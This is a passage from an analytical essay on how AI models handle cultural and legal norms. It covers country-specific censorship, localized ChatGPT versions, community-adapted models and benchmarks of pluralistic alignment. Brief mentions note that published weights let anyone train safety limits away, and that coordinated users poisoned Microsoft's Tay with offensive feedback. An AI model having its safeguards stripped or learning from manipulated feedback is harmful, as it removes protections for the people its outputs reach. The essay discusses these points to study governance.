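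The Board says that the researchers used few prompts, all in English, and tested the underlying models rather than the apps most people use. It adds that they didn't test users inside the restrictive jurisdictions and that the results may not hold for newer versions. The researchers also couldn't determine the cause, which might lie in the training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or some mixture. Suzor suggests in *An Export We Don’t Want* that a lack of care by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. The published study includes no replies from the companies. Meta funds the Board through a separate trust, and one of its models was among those tested, but it had no role in the research.

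### How many prompts a leak test needs

A developer that wants to check its own model for such a gap has to decide how many prompts to use. Suppose the true refusal rates are 34% and 14%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (a 5% two-sided test). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of independent prompts needed in each group is:

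*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p̄* is 0.24, so the first term in the brackets is about 1.184 and the second about 0.494. The square of their sum is 2.816, and dividing by 0.2², or 0.04, gives 70.4. The developer needs 71 prompts per group, or 142 in all.

This assumes that the answers are independent, but five answers to the same request are correlated because a model that refuses once will probably refuse again. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers to each request and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With five answers per request and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 3, so the developer needs 213 answers per group instead of 71.

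Answers about the same country are also correlated. If that correlation is 0.1, prompts about five countries give no more information than 50 independent prompts, however many the developer uses. To learn about restrictive countries in general, the developer should add countries rather than more prompts about the same ones. If it only wants to know whether its model applies Thai law outside Thailand, it can focus on Thailand, but it should still vary the wording and target of the prompts.

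### OpenAI's localized versions of ChatGPT

A separate version for each country could, in principle, keep local restrictions out of the global product. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* set out the company's rules for localization, or adapting a global model to one country's language, law and customs. The rules prohibit every version from enabling persecution or mass surveillance, for example, or eroding participation in civic processes.

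OpenAI makes two further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localization may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected answer will include a note on what type of information is missing and why.

Estonia, the first country in the programme, is an easy case. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students there that draws on the national curriculum and local teaching methods, which doesn't require hiding facts from them. But a curriculum also selects facts. A history course that spends weeks on the Soviet occupation and a day on Estonia's medieval trade gives students a particular balance, even if every statement is true. The promise makes sense here only if it means that a student who asks about something outside the curriculum still gets a full answer.

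The promise is harder to reconcile with legally required omissions. Suppose a user asks whether a government programme has worked, and the evidence is two successes and two failures. If the law forbids publishing the failures, ChatGPT can report only the successes. If it also says that the law required it to remove criticism of the government, the answer is less misleading because the user knows which side is missing. But she still doesn't know what the failures were, and the balance of facts in the answer has changed from two successes and two failures to two successes and no failures.

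Taken literally, then, the two promises conflict. OpenAI could avoid the conflict by having ChatGPT decline the whole question and name the law, but the user would lose the successes too. It could also narrow the first promise so that localization changes the facts only where the law requires it, and ChatGPT marks the change. That seems closer to what the company means.

Required additions would be a bigger problem. The policy provides for labelling added information, but if a government made ChatGPT insert a false statement, the label wouldn't make the answer accurate. A government might also forbid the label. OpenAI would then have to break the law, break its own promise, or withdraw the feature.

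The United Arab Emirates is a harder test than Estonia. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working with the technology company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. This version would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI planned to adapt an existing model through post-training, not build a new one.

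The global ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law prohibits content. This division usefully confines the political line to one version and lets the public see when content has been withheld from the other. A government can also reasonably set the tone of software its own staff use, as any employer can.

But the promise about facts covers products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, and a government version may not count as one. It could still affect the public if officials use it to draft school materials or answer citizens' questions, and only the officials would see the notices. OpenAI also has strong commercial reasons to keep the Emirati government happy. G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser, and an investment company that G42 backs holds shares in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to a multiyear partnership with G42 and Abu Dhabi's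 state oil company in November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push*. An outside audit comparing the two versions' answers on Emirati politics would therefore be more convincing than assurances from either party.

### Country-based limits on Grok's image editing

Limiting a restriction to one country works badly when the harm crosses borders. In January 2026, X faced an outcry because people were using Grok, its built-in AI model, to undress women and children in photographs. X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. Where generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear is illegal, X said it would also block users from doing so.

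The second measure depends on the user's location, so it protects the person in the picture only from users in countries that ban such images. If British law forbids them and another country's law allows them, a man in that other country can still make one of a woman in Manchester, and her colleagues can see it within minutes.

Unlike the Thai law, a ban on sexualized images made without consent protects the rights of others, which is a ground for restricting expression under Article 19. A developer that applies the ban worldwide restricts very little legitimate expression. X's first measure was therefore better designed than its second, although the first covered only the Grok account on X and not every product that uses the model.

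### Demands from a developer's own government

A foreign government can threaten a developer's business in that country, but the developer's home government also has power over its offices, staff and training runs. The home government's demands are therefore more likely to affect the model that everyone uses.

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the country's image. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of test questions that it ought not to answer and no more than 5% of acceptable ones. The 2023 rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer could meet them by filtering its domestic app and still release an unrestricted model abroad.

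This doesn't seem to be what happened with DeepSeek. The Board reached DeepSeek's models through an American cloud service, so the filters in the company's own app weren't involved. When DeepSeek-V3 gave an opinion on China's leaders or institutions, it was favourable all 60 times. DeepSeek-R1's opinion was favourable in 84% of 56 such answers, but in only 2% of its answers about Turkey. The preference was therefore very probably in the models themselves. Some of it may come from Chinese training text rather than deliberate instruction, given what the *Nature* study found about state media. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, others can at least try to correct this. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

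The United States puts pressure on AI developers through government purchasing. The White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) describes diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "destructive" ideologies that can distort AI. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into them. The order makes exceptions for national security systems and doesn't regulate what companies sell to other customers. But maintaining a separate government model costs money, so a company might change its general model to qualify, and users in Nigeria would then get a model altered to meet US government requirements.

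In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, argued in a proposed policy that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts a model's outputs to pursue ideological aims it doesn't disclose (FTC, 2026). According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), this would include changes made to comply with a state law. The FTC also suggested that federal law overrides state laws that require such changes. The policy's main target is Colorado's AI law, which can make developers liable when customers' use of their systems leads to discrimination.

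A company could avoid the charge of deception by disclosing its aims prominently, but disclosure in the small print of its terms of service would not be enough. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that the FTC does not object to blocking illegal content. A notice to users in Thailand about Thai law would therefore probably be acceptable. It might not be acceptable for a company to design a model that avoids criticizing the Thai king when answering Americans, without telling them. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, asked the agency to encourage clear labels on answers that rely on media controlled by hostile states.

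A serious weakness of the proposal is that someone has to decide which outputs are distorted. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. An agency that treats efforts against discrimination as ideology and its own view as accurate could pressure companies to adopt that view without ordering them to. Calvert points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, while the Oversight Board measured a difference in what models will write.

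## Letting communities adapt the system to their own norms

A developer that has learned a community's norms can write them into its product or leave that work to the community. Leibo and colleagues argue for the second option. In their 2024 theory, a company trains one general *base model* and stays responsible for its basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Communities and app developers then build their own versions from it and decide what else counts as appropriate in those versions. For example, a comedy-writing app for a religiously conservative country and one for a secular country could start from the same base model.

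A group can also start from another group's version. If the Keralite association in Toronto had one, a Keralite student society in Melbourne could copy it and change only the advice about living away from home.

In their 2025 essay, Leibo and colleagues give four principles for such a system:

- *Contextual grounding:* the system receives information about its setting.
- *Community customization:* communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
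- *Continual adaptation:* the system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval after its release.
- *Polycentric governance:* many centres share authority over the system, and each has a defined role.

The last idea comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries. In the job case, the young woman could tell her association's version of the system to be blunter with her. The association would decide how that version talks about duties to parents. The developer would stop it from helping anyone confine her to the house, and Canadian law would bind all of them.

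An unadapted model still follows someone's norms, so *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) describes the choice as one between documented adaptation and an unstated default.

A model's default advice can differ greatly from a community's. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared a top-voted comment on each of 11,565 posts from the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice with advice from four inexpensive models. The models used terms such as "gaslighting" about as often as people did. But commenters used about five times as much language urging action as validating feelings, while the models used about four times as much language validating feelings as urging action. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments leaned towards leaving the relationship, the models recommended leaving about half as often as people did.

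The models saw only the post, with no instruction to follow the forum's norms, so the study doesn't show how well an adapted version would do. Van Nuenen also doesn't treat the forum's advice as better, because voting there rewards certainty, and telling people to leave assumes that they have money and somewhere to go.

### Rules, weights and added software

The simplest way to adapt a branch is to write rules into its system prompt. A community can also keep a library of documents, such as past moderation decisions, and have software retrieve the relevant passages for each question.

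A more thorough method is to change the model's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine its answers. A community can fine-tune the model on example conversations or train it on members' ratings. Constitutional training, which Anthropic used in its public-input experiment, also changes the weights but starts from written principles. Finally, a community can add ordinary software, such as a calendar of religious festivals or a filter that holds certain replies for a moderator.

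| Method | Cost | Ease of inspection | Ease of reversal | Unwritten norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in the prompt | Low | High: members can read them | High: delete the rule | Poor |
| Retrieved documents | Low, plus upkeep of the library | Fairly high: the system can show the passage it used | High: remove the document | Fair, if the documents include past cases |
| Changed weights | High: examples, training and tests | Low: members have to infer the norm from answers | Mixed: an old copy is easy to restore, a single norm is hard to remove | Best |
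| Added software | Varies, but needs a programmer | High for programmers | High: switch it off | Poor, unless the software is itself a trained model |

Leibo and colleagues expect written rules to work well for broad bans, such as one on obscenity, and less well for details that depend on context. They expect the best systems to combine rules with training, and they think a modest number of good examples may be enough to teach a norm. The association could write a rule that its assistant should speak respectfully of parents, but it would probably need to collect examples to convey which tone makes a daughter's request defiant.

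A community that is still arguing about its rules should keep them in the prompt, where mistakes are cheap to undo.

### Stating the norm before answering

A model may have learned a norm and still leave it out of its answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, try to fix this by splitting the work between two models. A *generator* lists the norms that apply to the question, and a separate *responder*, whose weights stay fixed, answers the question given those norms. When a user asks for advice on sunscreen, for example, the generator might add a local expectation about modest clothing, and the responder would include suitable clothes in its advice.

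To train the generator, the team took 610 statements of norms from 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned them into 1,290 short scenarios in which someone had followed the norm, broken it, or not yet acted. The generator, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, learned to recover the norm from the scenario.

The main test used 483 questions from a collection called SafeWorld, which lists the norms a good answer should reflect. *Coverage* is the share of answers that contain at least one of the listed norms. *Faithfulness* is the share of an answer's claims about norms that match the list, averaged across answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model wrote all the answers, and another language model scored them.

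| Set-up | Coverage | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers directly | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Reasons first, then answers | 57.6% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 58.8% | 39.1% |
| Untrained generator writes the norms first | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% |
| Trained generator (NORMCRAFT) | 76.8% | 53.2% |

The trained generator improved both scores for all fourteen responders that the team tried, and generally helped small models the most. But asking for the norms in a separate step produced most of the gain in coverage. Even an untrained generator no bigger than the responder raised coverage to 75.4%. Two people also scored answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had written them. The untrained generator with three examples did slightly better than NORMCRAFT, at 75% coverage against 73%, but the sample was too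 small to tell whether the difference was real.

A prompt and a few examples may provide much of the benefit, which helps communities with little money. Members can also read and dispute written norms. But a wrong norm passes straight into the answer. The system doesn't estimate how likely a norm is to be correct, and it has no procedure for handling norms that conflict. The scores measure agreement with a reference list, mostly about countries, and no community was asked whether it approved of the answers.

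### Matching an organization's decisions and its reasons

A community may also want its version to decide cases as its own members would. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested whether models weigh facts as an organization does, or only reach the same decisions. They fitted a statistical model to an organization's past decisions to estimate how much weight each fact carried, did the same for a language model's decisions on the same cases, and compared the two lists of weights:

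cos θ = (*β*org · *β*LLM) / (‖*β*org‖ ‖*β*LLM‖)

The score is 1 when the relative weights are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they tend to point in opposite directions. If an organization gave two facts weights of 3 and 1, and a model gave them 1 and 3, the score would be (3 + 3) / 10 = 0.6.

The first test used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. The researchers coded them for 45 facts, such as delays or problems with access to a lawyer. Ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84. When the researchers told the models how the court had weighed the facts, three that had started with lower scores clearly improved. GPT-5.4-nano, which had started lowest of the three, rose by 0.91.

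The second test used a German dataset of consumer credit decisions from the 1990s. Five models scored between −0.25 and 0.06, and none scored above 0.21 even when given the bank's weights.

Weller and Barkett warn that a model can make the right decisions for the wrong reasons, but their data only partly support this. On the court cases, models that weighed the facts like the court also tended to decide like it (correlation 0.85). On the credit cases, the models matched the bank's decisions only 44% to 54% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%.

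The credit cases show that models with similar accuracy can apply very different policies. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants with 52.5% accuracy, while GPT-5.4-mini approved 68% with 48.3% accuracy. A community that checked only its version's accuracy could miss a difference that large.

The bank had also given weight to applicants' sex and to whether they were foreign workers. When the researchers described the bank's policy, the models relied more on legitimate facts such as the applicant's checking account, but four of the five relied less on foreign-worker status. Weller and Barkett can't yet tell whether safety training made the models resist discrimination or whether they are bad at adopting a policy from a description. If it was resistance, the base model was limiting how far an organization could adapt it, much as the branching proposal intends.

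A model's explanations of its decisions are a poor substitute for this kind of test. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, even though giving the model the bank's policy cut the weight of that status in its decisions from 0.15 to 0.03.

### A Swiss model and a Catholic assistant

Switzerland has a regional model called Apertus, built by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Its makers publish the training data and code. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, public institutions and companies can inspect the model and adapt it to their own needs. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* reports that, for sensitive topics, the team applied the principles of a "Swiss AI Charter" based on constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building, and used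 another language model to check whether Apertus's answers fitted them. CSCS (2026) describes a release cycle that includes feedback from use and communal red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for faults.

Apertus's makers trained it from scratch instead of adapting a company's model. This let them choose the training text, but it took up to 4,096 specialised chips, and the first version generally scored below the leading open models on broad tests. "Swiss" is also a broad label for a community. Neutrality and consensus may guide an answer about a referendum, but they don't settle how much say parents in Geneva or Appenzell should have in a daughter's career.

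Magisterium AI, a Catholic assistant, takes the cheaper approach of relying on a library. It draws on 27,000 church documents, and its developer, Longbeard, claims up to 100,000 monthly users, according to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?*. Its founder aims to make church teaching available to anyone in their own language, according to *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025).

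The product has a scholarly advisory board, but Longbeard is a private company, not an organ of the Church. The Catholic columnist Phyllis Zagano objected that the product doesn't always give correct teaching (Zagano 2025). An advantage of relying on documents is that critics like her can compare its answers with the texts.

### The job question in two versions

Suppose the Keralite association and r/relationship_advice each ran a version of the system, and the young woman asked both whether it is acceptable to take the job against her parents' wishes.

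The association's version might first ask whether her parents depend on her. It could tell her that many families in the community would expect her to seek their agreement, though members differ, and suggest that an uncle her parents trust raise the subject. It might also help her plan visits and money for home. This advice takes her relatives' reactions seriously and gives her a way to avoid conflict with them. But she may never hear that she could reasonably go without their agreement, and she is worse off if the association's leaders are more traditional than its members.

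The forum's version would probably tell her that she is an adult and should accept the offer, then inform her parents. If she has spent months waiting for permission, a clear answer may be what she needs. But she loses help with the consequences, because the advice assumes she could cope with a break with her family and includes little about how to avoid one.

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, call these two failures *over-culturalizing*, or enforcing a general norm on someone it may not fit, and *over-personalizing*, or treating a stated preference as enough while ignoring the setting. They gave models scenes in which a person's wishes conflict with local custom, such as a dinner guest in India who wants to start eating before the host. A Mistral model almost always followed the custom, even when both people in the scene preferred not to. A Llama model was the most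 likely to follow the preference instead. Most of the models were small, but a community should still test a base model for both tendencies before choosing it, because the community's own version may inherit them.

If her father has taken her passport, the base model's safety limits should make both versions tell her how to get help safely. Sending an uncle to talk to him might put her in danger, and so might announcing that she is leaving.

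### An extremist group's version

Leibo and colleagues discuss the hardest case for their proposal, an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. The company behind the base model could block this, but the proposal was meant to avoid having a powerful company decide which communities may have their own norms. They write that there is "clearly no single answer" and that the right response depends on the circumstances and the law. They suggest that affected groups might help write the policy.

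Leibo and colleagues answer the related charge of relativism in their 2025 essay. They argue that not every norm is acceptable, because living together depends on shared procedures and on condemning some extreme acts, such as war crimes. They defend these limits as practical ways to protect pluralism, not as timeless truths. This explains why a base model should have limits, but not where a company should set them.

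A company could start by asking whether a community's version of the system mainly guides the group's own members or mainly harms other people. A version that follows a strict church's teaching on divorce would pass this test, while one that denies the Holocaust would fail because it spreads falsehoods about the victims of a genocide and insults the survivors. The test is less useful for a group that teaches its members to despise another faith but tells them to leave that faith's followers alone.

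Even a well-chosen limit works only while the company controls the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can cut off a group that breaks the rules. If it publishes the weights, anyone with some skill can train the limits away, so the openness that lets a Swiss school adapt Apertus also helps an extremist. Apertus has an acceptable use policy, but a commenter in *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, pointed out that people who receive a redistributed copy under the model's open licence don't have to agree to that policy.

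### Members harmed by their own community's norms

Leibo and colleagues don't assume that a norm is good because a community holds it. They cite research showing that coworkers ask women more often than men to take on thankless tasks at work, and that women agree more often. An office assistant that learned from common practice might keep giving those tasks to women.

Their main safeguard is that people can leave. They argue that if communities compete for users, one that tolerates harmful discrimination will struggle to attract new members. They base this on a 1956 model by the economist Charles Tiebout, in which people move to the town whose services and taxes suit them. But they admit the comparison may fail when members have close ties and leaving is too hard.

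In the job case, the young woman can close the association's app far more easily than she can replace her family. If she can still open a general assistant, she can at least get a second opinion without giving up either. A community version is much more dangerous when it is the only assistant available, for instance on a phone her parents control.

Members of a community may also disagree about a norm more than outsiders expect. Borah and colleagues asked people in five countries to judge their scenes and found the least agreement when participants judged their own culture. The models could often pick the majority's choice but were poor at predicting how divided people were. A version of the system that presents the majority's view as the community's view could therefore make a dissenting daughter feel more alone than she is.

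Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend letting NORMCRAFT users contest a generated norm and decline advice based on it. That would help the young woman only if the association's version showed her which norm it was using.

### Small groups and people with several communities

Members have to correct a shared assistant, and Leibo and colleagues recognise that everyone would rather leave this to someone else. Suppose checking one answer takes a member five minutes and the correction later saves every member three seconds. In a forum of 200, members save ten minutes in total, so the check is worthwhile for the group, though not for the person who does it. In a forum of 50, they save two and a half minutes, so the check isn't worthwhile even for the group.

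Leibo and colleagues reply that correcting others shows commitment to the group and earns trust, which gives people some reason to do it. Small groups could also start from a similar group's version, or buy a set of training examples and add a few of their own. All of this makes adaptation easier, but a group of twelve families will probably still have to use a version made for somebody else. It also can't count on the developer, since *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes that most developers lack incentives to share control with communities.

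People who belong to several communities could use a different version of the system for each purpose, much as they use different apps now. This works when the purposes are separate, as when a nurse consults her hospital's assistant about a dosage and her parish's about a baptism. It doesn't work for the young woman, whose single question concerns her as a daughter, a Keralite, a Torontonian and perhaps a Catholic. She can compare answers from several versions, but the proposal gives her no way to decide which should prevail.

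Leibo and colleagues expect users to sort themselves into groups with similar norms. But they also cite Michael Walzer's hypothesis that societies have less conflict when people have more complex identities, because opponents can more easily find common ground. Assistants that each speak for a single community could make that common ground harder to find.

### When versions meet

Customizing an assistant doesn't change what other people find acceptable. As Leibo and colleagues point out, even if someone has trained an assistant to use racist slurs at home, those slurs are still inappropriate in its messages to anyone else.

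This is clear enough within one group, but less so when the young woman's assistant and her father's follow different communities' norms and try to arrange a family meeting. Hers proposes Sunday at three and counts this as honest and efficient. His treats it as disrespectful to set a time before asking the eldest uncle. The assistants need a procedure for setting the date, such as first letting each side name the people it must consult, but they don't need to agree about respect. Leibo and colleagues make the same point about legislatures, where opponents can pass laws together because they follow shared rules of debate.

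Some people will object to another community's version of the system even if they never encounter it. A secular group may be outraged that a religious version tells daughters to defer to their parents, and the religious group may be just as outraged that a secular version tells daughters to leave. Leibo and colleagues describe tolerating whole groups that one finds unacceptable as a hard problem that personalization doesn't solve.

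### Noticing and correcting a wrong norm

A community can tell that its version has a norm wrong when members argue with its answers, moderators reverse its decisions or people stop using it. Leibo and colleagues propose that the system learn continually from such disapproval. They consider a button for approval or disapproval too crude, and suggest that software also detect disapproval in what people write and learn from moderators' records.

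Leibo and colleagues explain that people who dislike a norm often keep quiet while they expect to be punished for objecting, then abandon it quickly once they see others do so. An assistant that learned only from public comments might enforce such a norm until it collapsed. Anonymous polls could reveal this hidden dislike earlier, particularly if they reached former members of the community.

Feedback can also be dishonest. In 2016, a group of users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages. Leibo and colleagues suggest testing systems against coordinated attacks and delaying each newly learned norm until it has passed safety checks. In their 2025 essay, they add that feedback mechanisms should be decentralized and grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but they don't explain how to build such a mechanism.

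Delaying changes to a community's norms protects it from pranksters but keeps outdated norms in force longer. A reasonable compromise is to suspend a seriously disputed norm quickly and adopt its replacement slowly. In the meantime, the assistant can tell users that members disagree.

Communities also need the power to correct the system. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), which concerns the Hakka language and culture, lists enforceable decision and correction rights among the things a culturally grounded system should provide. An association that can only email suggestions to a developer has no such rights. *Plurification in/of language technology* (2026) adds that communities need a long-term role in governing these systems so they can revise the systems as norms shift.

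Suppose the association's version tells daughters to get their father's agreement before accepting a job in another city, but most members no longer criticise daughters who don't. The association can delete the rule the same evening if it is in the prompt, but must retrain the model or restore an earlier copy if it is in the weights. It should then test the new version with pairs of questions that differ only in whether the father has agreed, because the advice may still depend on his agreement even if the model's output states that the rule has been dropped.

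## Training one model to represent several communities' views

If each community has its own version of the model, the young woman has to reconcile their advice herself. A developer could instead train one model to represent several communities' views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*, a roadmap for this research, that ordinary training on human preferences fits a model to an average person and treats disagreement as noise. They define three ways for a model to do better, which they call Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

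### Three kinds of pluralistic answer

Let *x* be a question, *y* an answer and *M* the model. An answer is *correct* if people can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of them, whatever their background, would accept it. For example, the question of whether Canadian law lets an adult move to another city has a correct answer. Other answers are only *reasonable*, meaning that the evidence for them is suggestive but inconclusive, or that "significant swaths of the population would agree" with them. The set of all reasonable answers to *x* is its *Overton window*, *W*(*x*). The term comes from political science, where it means the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.

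*Overton pluralism* requires the model to present the whole window, so that *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*). If asked about the job, the model might reply that many people would leave the decision to the daughter, some would expect her to get her parents' agreement, and others would first ask whether her parents depend on her.

*Steerable pluralism* requires the model to answer from a given perspective on request, such as that of a faith, a culture or a school of philosophy, and to represent it faithfully. If a user asks how a strict Catholic would see a question, the model should answer from that standpoint.

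*Distributional pluralism* requires the model to give each answer as often as a reference population *G* would. If 70% of *G* would tell a user to go and 30% would tell her to stay, the model tells about 70 in every 100 such users to go and the rest to stay. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating populations, such as when testing a survey before paying real respondents. They also say this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

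### The choice of community stays open

These definitions leave open which community counts. For an Overton answer, someone has to decide whose agreement makes a view reasonable. Suppose 3% of Canadians think a grown daughter needs her parents' consent to move, but 40% of Canadian Keralites do. If the developer counts any view with at least 10% support as reasonable, this one would qualify in a survey of Canadian Keralites but not in a survey of all Canadians. With a very low cut-off, the model may present a fringe view as equal to a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that the models of the time were bad at this.

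With steerable pluralism, whoever writes the instruction chooses which community's views the model represents. That may be the young woman, her father if he set up the assistant on her phone, or the operator of the app. The developer still decides which perspectives the model refuses to represent. An instruction that uses a broad label such as "Indian" may produce a stereotype.

Distributional pluralism requires choosing a population whose distribution of answers the model should match. Sorensen and colleagues raise, but do not answer, the question of which population a general model such as ChatGPT should match. Adults in Kerala, adults in Toronto and 24-year-old women would probably each split differently on the job question.

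Wu and Bodhwani, whose survey of the field covers work up to October 2026, therefore ask two separate questions about any claim of pluralism: what the model should do with disagreement, and whose judgments define success. They found 70 relevant works, but only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a group of real people to test it against. Some of the 29 tested more than one combination:

| Form | Population as a whole | Country or region | Subgroup |
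| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The counts depend on the survey's strict criteria, so an empty cell doesn't prove that nobody has worked on the problem. But the two empty cells for Overton pluralism matter to the job case. To tell the young woman what range of views Keralites in Toronto hold, an assistant needs to give an Overton answer for a subgroup, and the survey found no eligible study that had tested one.

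### How much of the range models cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of the range of American views eight models cover. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. Software grouped people who had voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

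The score for a question is the share of viewpoints the answer covers. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. If viewpoints were weighted by their share of supporters, it would score 0.66.

The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score, with little difference between the best and the worst. Combining the best answer for each viewpoint from any of the models would have raised the score to only 0.69, so some views were not represented well by any model. On the weighted score, seven of the eight did worse than a hypothetical model that represented only the most common view on each question. That comparison may be too harsh, because people in a large group can disagree about whether an answer represents them. The models, which included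 GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also much less capable than current ones.

On the 15 questions and seven models that the benchmark shared with an earlier study of political slant, models that covered more views tended to look more slanted towards Democrats (correlation −0.41, where lower slant scores mean a stronger Democratic lean). Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but coverage and apparent neutrality are clearly different qualities, since a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most people's views.

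A model could also raise its coverage score by inventing opinions, because the score doesn't penalize views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring *validity* as well, which is the share of the views in an answer that people actually hold. If people hold four views on the job question and a model lists six, three of them real, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/6.

Ordinary post-training may already push models towards Overton answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the small model Llama 2 before and after post-training on 434 disputed yes-or-no questions. Before post-training, the model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers varied from one attempt to the next. Afterwards, it more often gave both sides in one answer, and repeated answers agreed more. In a related test, the information missing from the post-trained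 model's answers was mostly unhelpful. But the comparison used the model's earlier answers as the standard, so it couldn't detect a view that was missing both before and after post-training.

### A main model that consults community models

One way to supply missing views is to get them from other models. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built a system that works in four steps:

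1. The developer collects text from several communities.
2. It fine-tunes a separate small model on each community's text.
3. When a user asks a question, every small model writes a comment on it.
4. A larger main model uses the comments to answer.

The last step depends on the form of pluralism. For an Overton answer, the main model summarises all the comments. For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its reply on it. For a distributional answer, it reads each comment separately and calculates its probability of choosing each option given that comment. The system combines these distributions, *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, into a weighted average, *d* = Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1 and could reflect each community's share of the population.

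The method doesn't change the main model's weights, so it works with a commercial model that outsiders can't retrain. A community that is left out can also add its own small model.

Modular Pluralism used six community models, trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and Reddit posts. The team compared the system with the main model alone, the main model instructed to reflect diverse values, and a version that used only the best-suited community model. On a test of how many relevant values an answer covers, Modular Pluralism beat the best alternative by 27.8% with Llama 2 13B and by 50.3% with ChatGPT. In a steerability test, ChatGPT predicted the most common survey answer of Americans with a given attribute, such as a party or religion. It was right 56.4% of the time with the community models and 53.1% without them.

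On national opinion surveys, the distance between the system's answers and the real distributions fell by 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria. The community models had learned mainly from American sources. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7% on average, and adding an Asian one reduced it for Japan and India by 5.2%. These gains are modest. A whole continent is also a very crude community, and a model of "Asian culture" would give the young woman little information about Kerala.

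On average, the main model also included only about half of the community models' comments in its final answers, and a third of the sentences in those answers contained nothing from the comments.

Choosing the weights is a political problem as well as a technical one. Wu and Bodhwani point out that equal weights give a group more influence if it is divided into more parts. Suppose one community model gives the parents' side a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, for an average of 0.5. If the developer replaces the first with separate Catholic and Hindu models that each give 0.8, the average rises to 0.6, even though nobody's views have changed.

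### The VITAL health tests

Later tests on health questions were much less favourable to Modular Pluralism. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, assembled about 13,100 situations and 5,400 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as vaccination, drawing on existing surveys and collections of moral dilemmas. They ran eight main models with the same alternatives that Feng and colleagues had used. The table gives the percentage of relevant values that the post-trained models' answers covered:

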